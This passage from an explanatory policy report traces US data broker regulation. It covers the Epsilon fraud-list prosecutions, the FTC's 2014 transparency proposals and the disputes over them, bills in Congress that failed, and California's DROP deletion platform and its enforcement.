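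The sales continued throughout the FTC's study, including on the day Hudson said that the misuses "do not occur". The sales also exposed a weakness in the DMA's legal argument. A rule limiting marketing data to marketing would not have protected anyone, because the swindlers used the data for marketing, to choose whom to write to. The FCRA did not apply either, since nobody was deciding whether the victims were eligible for anything. Accurate predictions did more damage here than wrong ones, because they led the fraudsters to people likely to pay.

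The harm in the Epsilon case came from modeled lists, the kind of product behind many segments, combined with the company's failure to turn away clients it knew were dishonest. The case does not show the unequal prices or refused insurance that Ramirez asked about. Prosecutors punished the company under existing criminal law, but only after nine years of sales. The Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data* later reported that $122 million had been returned to more than 200,000 victims. A second company, KBM Group, made similar admissions in 2021, and the two companies paid a total of $191 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Consumer Data Victim Compensation*.

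Brokers have continued to sell lists of vulnerable people. In January 2026 CalPrivacy, California's privacy regulator, announced a $45,000 fine for Datamasters, a Texas company that was not among the nine brokers the FTC studied. Datamasters had bought and resold the contact details of millions of people with Alzheimer's disease, drug addiction and other conditions, The Record's *CPPA fines data broker selling lists of Alzheimer's patients* reported. It also sold lists of people by age, perceived race and political views. Michael Macko, the regulator's head of enforcement, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *California Shuts Down Health Data Resales By Unregistered Brokers* that "in the wrong hands" such lists could be used for more than advertising. The fine was for failing to register as a data broker, according to Inside Privacy's *CalPrivacy Announces $45,000 Fine Against Data Broker for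 Delete Act Violations*, and the case did not establish that any buyer had misused the lists.

The FTC warned in 2014 that people search products could expose public officials to retaliation. In June 2025 a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota state legislator, and her husband at their home. The authorities charged Vance Boelter with the murders and found notebooks in his car that listed 11 people search sites. One notebook gave Hortman's home address beside her name. The sites included Intelius, one of the nine companies in the FTC's study (Oremus and Jiménez 2025, *Suspect in Minnesota shootings listed 45 officials in notebook*). The Record quoted an FBI affidavit that described finding such sites as part of Boelter's preparation.

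If he used them, the harm came from raw data, in this case a home address, and from services that sell to anyone without asking why. But The Independent noted that the affidavit did not say whether he had visited the sites. He could also have found an official's address in other public sources. The newspaper also recalled a 2020 case in which the victim's family was more certain that data brokers were involved. Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey whose son was shot dead at their home, said the killer had used data brokers to compile "a complete dossier" on the family, including her route to work.

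## The law the FTC proposed and what became of it

Most of the nine brokers already let people see some of their data or opt out of some uses of it. They did this voluntarily, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) largely did not cover the products in the study. The FTC counted how many brokers offered each kind of control.

| Product type | Brokers | See data | Correct data | Opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
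| Marketing | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Risk mitigation | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People search | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The counts make these controls look better than they were. A marketing broker might show a woman only her name and a few general interests, such as "Travel Enthusiast" or "Green Consumer". Brokers typically withheld what their algorithms had inferred, so she might not learn that one had labelled her "Financially Challenged". She might have to send a copy of her passport or driving licence to see even her name and interests.

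Opting out took less paperwork, but it did not remove the data. Brokers suppressed it, which meant keeping the record but leaving it out of their marketing products. They kept the record so that they would recognize Jane Doe when a source sent her details again. Suppression could take several weeks, and some brokers said they might still use her data in anonymous totals. One broker did not make clear that its opt-out covered only marketing products, which were a small part of its business.

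The three people search companies let people look themselves up but handled mistakes differently. One corrected only email addresses, one let people add remarks to their profiles, and one checked disputed facts with its source and fixed errors within 24 hours. None would delete a profile. They said deletion would be futile because their software would copy the same information from the web again.

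### What the FTC asked for

The FTC wanted Congress to consider making such controls compulsory and easier to find. It divided its proposals by product, and some applied to the shops, websites and phone companies that people deal with directly.

| Product type | Duties for brokers | Duties for companies that deal with the public |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Join a central portal; let people see their data and opt out; disclose that they draw inferences, and where their data comes from | Tell customers that they share data with brokers and let them refuse; get express consent before collecting and sharing sensitive data |
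| Risk mitigation | Let people see the data behind a decision and correct errors, where appropriate | Name the broker when its product limits someone's ability to complete a transaction |
| People search | Let people see their data and opt out; disclose sources and the limits of the opt-out | None |

The central portal would be a website where brokers identified themselves, described their practices and linked to their own pages where people could see their data and opt out. Some companies objected that a site listing every broker would overwhelm people. The FTC suggested limiting it to the largest brokers, perhaps fifty. The portal had a precedent in the website that the FCRA requires the nationwide credit bureaus to run, where people can get free annual credit reports.

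Brokers would have to show people their data "at a reasonable level of detail". Brokers held thousands of facts and labels, and the FTC thought a complete list would be very hard to digest. It wanted people to see the range of categories a broker had put them in, including any sensitive ones. Most people agree that AIDS, diabetes and depression are sensitive, but they differ over labels such as "balding" or "overweight", so the FTC proposed letting each person see and suppress such labels.

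For marketing data, the FTC wanted brokers to disclose the names or categories of their sources, so that people could fix an error where it began, but it did not ask for a right to correct mistakes. Correcting errors at the source might work for a property deed, but much less well for a fact that brokers had resold several times.

The FTC wanted people to be able to correct errors after failing an identity or fraud check. A phone company that turned a customer away, for example, would have to name the broker it had relied on. The broker could then show the customer the result, the codes that explained it, the range of possible results and a description of how it had reached the result. It would not have to show every item of data, since some products used hundreds. The FTC also wanted safeguards to stop impostors from changing accurate records, and lighter duties for less important transactions.

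### How the portal would have worked

Suppose a woman buys sugar-free sweets for her father from an online shop. Under the FTC's plan, the shop would have to display a prominent notice that it shares data with brokers, name them and let her refuse the sharing. If the law treated the purchase as health information, the shop would need her consent before sharing it.

A consumer who missed the notice could go to the portal later. She would follow a link to one broker, prove who she was, and perhaps find "Diabetes Interest" among her categories, with retail purchases listed as a source. She could then opt out. If the portal listed fifty brokers, she would have to repeat this 49 times to reach the others.

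Even then, some of her data could remain in use. A broker might not connect her request with another record under a different spelling of her name, and her details might still appear in her husband's record. The broker would also keep the label in its files, where a thief could steal it. Brokers too small for the portal could go on selling the label.

The FTC accepted that many people would not look at their data and that some who did would not understand how brokers used it. It argued that the portal would still be worth having, because regulators, researchers and consumer groups could use it to check whether brokers described their practices accurately.

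### Disagreements over the remedies

Commissioner Joshua Wright supported a law giving people access to their data, but he doubted much of the rest. He saw too little evidence that the benefits to people of an opt-out from all marketing uses would exceed its costs. He thought the portal might be useful in theory, but wanted a rigorous study of consumers' preferences before the FTC recommended it. The FTC had asked the brokers how many people used their existing controls, and the answers would have helped to address his doubts, but it published no totals.

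Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill wanted more than the majority recommended. They thought the law should make brokers take reasonable steps to ensure that the original source of their data, such as a retailer, had given people notice and a choice. They also wanted the law to require brokers to guard against clients' unlawful uses of the data. The full Commission recommended guarding against such uses only as a best practice. Ramirez and Brill had two of the four votes, one short of a majority.

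Brill explained in her separate statement how such a duty could work. A broker would verify each client's identity, investigate the client before selling it data and monitor it afterwards. Some brokers already monitored clients by "seeding" their databases, which meant adding invented records to see how clients used the data. Brill argued that brokers were better placed than consumers to notice abuse.

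The Epsilon case supports Brill's argument. A portal would have helped only victims who found it and opted out, while a duty to watch clients would have applied to every list the company sold. The duty might not have stopped employees who already knew their clients were fraudsters, but it would have given the FTC a specific rule to enforce before anyone proved a criminal conspiracy.

Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, also wanted the law to include this duty. In *Statement of Susan Grant, CFA Director of Consumer Protection*, Grant (2014) otherwise strongly supported the FTC's proposals.

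The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, was much less satisfied. EPIC's *FTC Report on Data Brokers Fails to Address Consumer Privacy Concerns* (2014) called the recommendations "modest" and complained that they did not deal with the profiling and scoring of consumers. Its director, Marc Rotenberg, told Lohr that the FTC had left too much for individuals to do. He suggested requiring brokers to contact people before selling their information to, for example, an insurer or a government agency.

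Rotenberg's idea would have spared people the search for brokers they had never heard of. It would have been expensive for bulk lists, and a broker with an old address would have sent the warning to the wrong place. But it addressed how the data was used, which was the subject of Ramirez's own examples, whereas an opt-out from marketing would not tell people that an insurer had bought a label about them.

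### Two bills in Congress

Congress already had two relevant bills when the FTC published its report. Senators Jay Rockefeller and Edward Markey, both Democrats, had introduced the US Senate's *Data Broker Accountability and Transparency Act* (2014), or S. 2025, on 12 February. It would have required brokers to:

- follow reasonable procedures to make their data as accurate as possible, with an exception for fraud and identity databases
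- let people review their data free of charge at least once a year
- investigate disputes and correct errors of their own, or direct people to the public record that was wrong
- stop using, sharing or selling a person's data for marketing if she asked

Under the bill, the FTC would have written the detailed rules, including one for a central website listing the brokers. State attorneys general could have sought penalties of up to $16,000 for each violation. The bill's accuracy requirements went further than the FTC's plan because they also covered marketing data. But the bill did not require retailers to tell customers about data sharing, or phone companies to explain a failed identity check.

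Representatives Bobby Rush, a Democrat, and Joe Barton, a Republican, introduced H.R. 4400 in the House on 4 April with four other Democrats. According to BillTrack50's *Data Accountability and Trust Act* (2014), it was largely a data security bill that would have made companies protect personal data and report breaches. Brokers would also have had to verify the accuracy of their data, let people review it, and correct mistakes. The bill would have overridden state information security laws.

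The Direct Marketing Association (DMA) had attacked the Senate bill as soon as it appeared. AdExchanger's *Direct Marketers Speak Out Against New Data Protection Legislation* (2014) reported that the DMA's chief executive, Linda Woolley, accused Rockefeller of wanting to "hamstring" an innovative industry "for no good reason". Peggy Hudson, the DMA's head of government affairs, argued that Congress had required access and correction only for data used to decide on eligibility, and that extending these requirements to marketing data would make it harder to keep secure.

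Her security argument had some merit, because a broker that lets people see their files has to guard against impostors. The FTC also wanted Congress to weigh the risk of impersonation. Epsilon was less critical of the bill than the DMA, saying that it had long followed many of the procedures in it.

Ramirez told reporters the day the report came out that she hoped Rockefeller would take up some of its recommendations, according to Next TV's *FTC: Data Brokers Lack Transparency*. Rockefeller welcomed the findings. He said the report "echoes findings" of his own committee's inquiry, according to the law firm Hunton (2014). But neither bill got out of committee. The Senate took no further action on S. 2025 after referring it to Rockefeller's committee the day he introduced it, according to BillTrack50 (2014). Both bills died when that Congress ended on 3 January 2015, the day Rockefeller left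 the Senate.

### Later federal attempts

Other members revived the Senate bill several times, including House versions in 2016 and 2020. Markey drafted his own version, the US Senate's *Data Broker Accountability and Transparency Act of 2019* (2019). The last House version had only Democratic sponsors and died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Data Broker Accountability and Transparency Act of 2020* (2020).

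Congress did pass a data broker law in April 2024, but for national security reasons. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act bars brokers from transferring sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. It gives people no right to see their data or opt out.

In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed extending the existing law instead. Under the proposed rule, a company that sold data on people's income, credit history, credit scores or debt payments would generally have counted as a consumer reporting agency, however the buyer used the data. This would have closed part of the gap the FTC had described. The Bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, after a change of administration.

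The US Senate's *Data Elimination and Limiting Extensive Tracking and Exchange Act* (2025) goes further than the FTC's proposal. Introduced in April 2025 by the Republican Bill Cassidy and two Democrats, it would make brokers register every year and create a system through which a person could ask all of them at once to delete her data. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

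### California's deletion platform

California has already built such a system. Its Delete Act, signed in October 2023, led to the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which the regulator CalPrivacy opened to residents on 1 January 2026. Oregon, Texas and Vermont also require data brokers to register, according to Leavitt's *California Launches DROP, a Free Data Broker Information Deletion Platform for Residents*.

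A resident fills in one form in less than ten minutes. As CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains, the platform converts her details into hashes, the kind of code that Facebook and its brokers used to match people. Brokers download the hashes, compare them with their own records and delete any that match. She can track her request with an ID number.

Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days. They then have 45 days to delete the matching data, opt the person out or confirm that they have no matching record, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live* (2026). A request could therefore take about 90 days.

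Hashing keeps people's details private, but it requires exact matches because two spellings of a name produce unrelated codes. A marketing broker that treats "Jane Dae" and "Jane Doe" as the same person when it adds golf to her interests could therefore fail to match the names when she asks for her data to be deleted. CalPrivacy advises people to improve their chances of a match by adding optional details, such as a phone's advertising ID or a vehicle identification number.

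The platform solves several problems that the FTC's portal would have left unsolved. One request goes to every registered broker, large or small, so Jane does not have to follow fifty links. Brokers must delete her data as well as stop selling it. They also keep a suppression list so that they do not collect or sell it again, according to JD Supra's *California's Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*. If they cannot resolve a deletion request, they must at least treat it as an opt-out.

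However, brokers do not have to delete information that the government makes public, so a people search company may be able to keep a home address it took from a property deed.

California's platform deletes data without showing it to anyone, so it also lacks the part of the FTC's plan that even Wright supported. A resident who wants to know what a broker has concluded about her must still ask that broker under the state's 2018 privacy law. For *Consumer Beware!*, the 2025 study that found vague and contradictory inferences, researchers sent access requests to all 543 brokers then registered in California. More than 40% did not respond. Some that did respond asked for personal details they did not already hold to verify the requester's identity.

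The study tested requests to see data, not to delete it, and took place before the platform opened. It still suggests that a legal right is much less useful when each company handles requests in its own way.

Few people had been using their right to deletion either. Nearly 150 of about 570 registered brokers reported receiving no deletion requests from Californians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*. But more than 300,000 people had signed up for the platform by early June 2026, according to CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026), and more than 500,000 by 25 August, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026). That is only a little over 1% of the state's population, but it is better evidence that people want a central website than the FTC could offer Wright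 in 2014.

The brokers were slower. CalPrivacy reported at its August board meeting that only about 30% of registered brokers had begun processing requests, according to Safar (2026), in *California DROP Is Now Enforceable. Are Data Brokers Ready?*. The other 70% were not necessarily breaking the law, since they had until the middle of September to log in for the first time. Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026) noted that the regulator plans to review what brokers did in the first 90 days.

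Brokers that fail to register or to delete data face fines of $200 a day, according to Apostol (2026), in *California Launches DROP Centralized Data Deletion Tool for Residents*. The Act applies the deletion fine to each request, so a broker that failed to carry out 1,000 valid requests could owe $200,000 a day. CalPrivacy's early enforcement included cases against companies that had not registered, such as Datamasters. From January 2028, brokers must also undergo an independent audit every three years.
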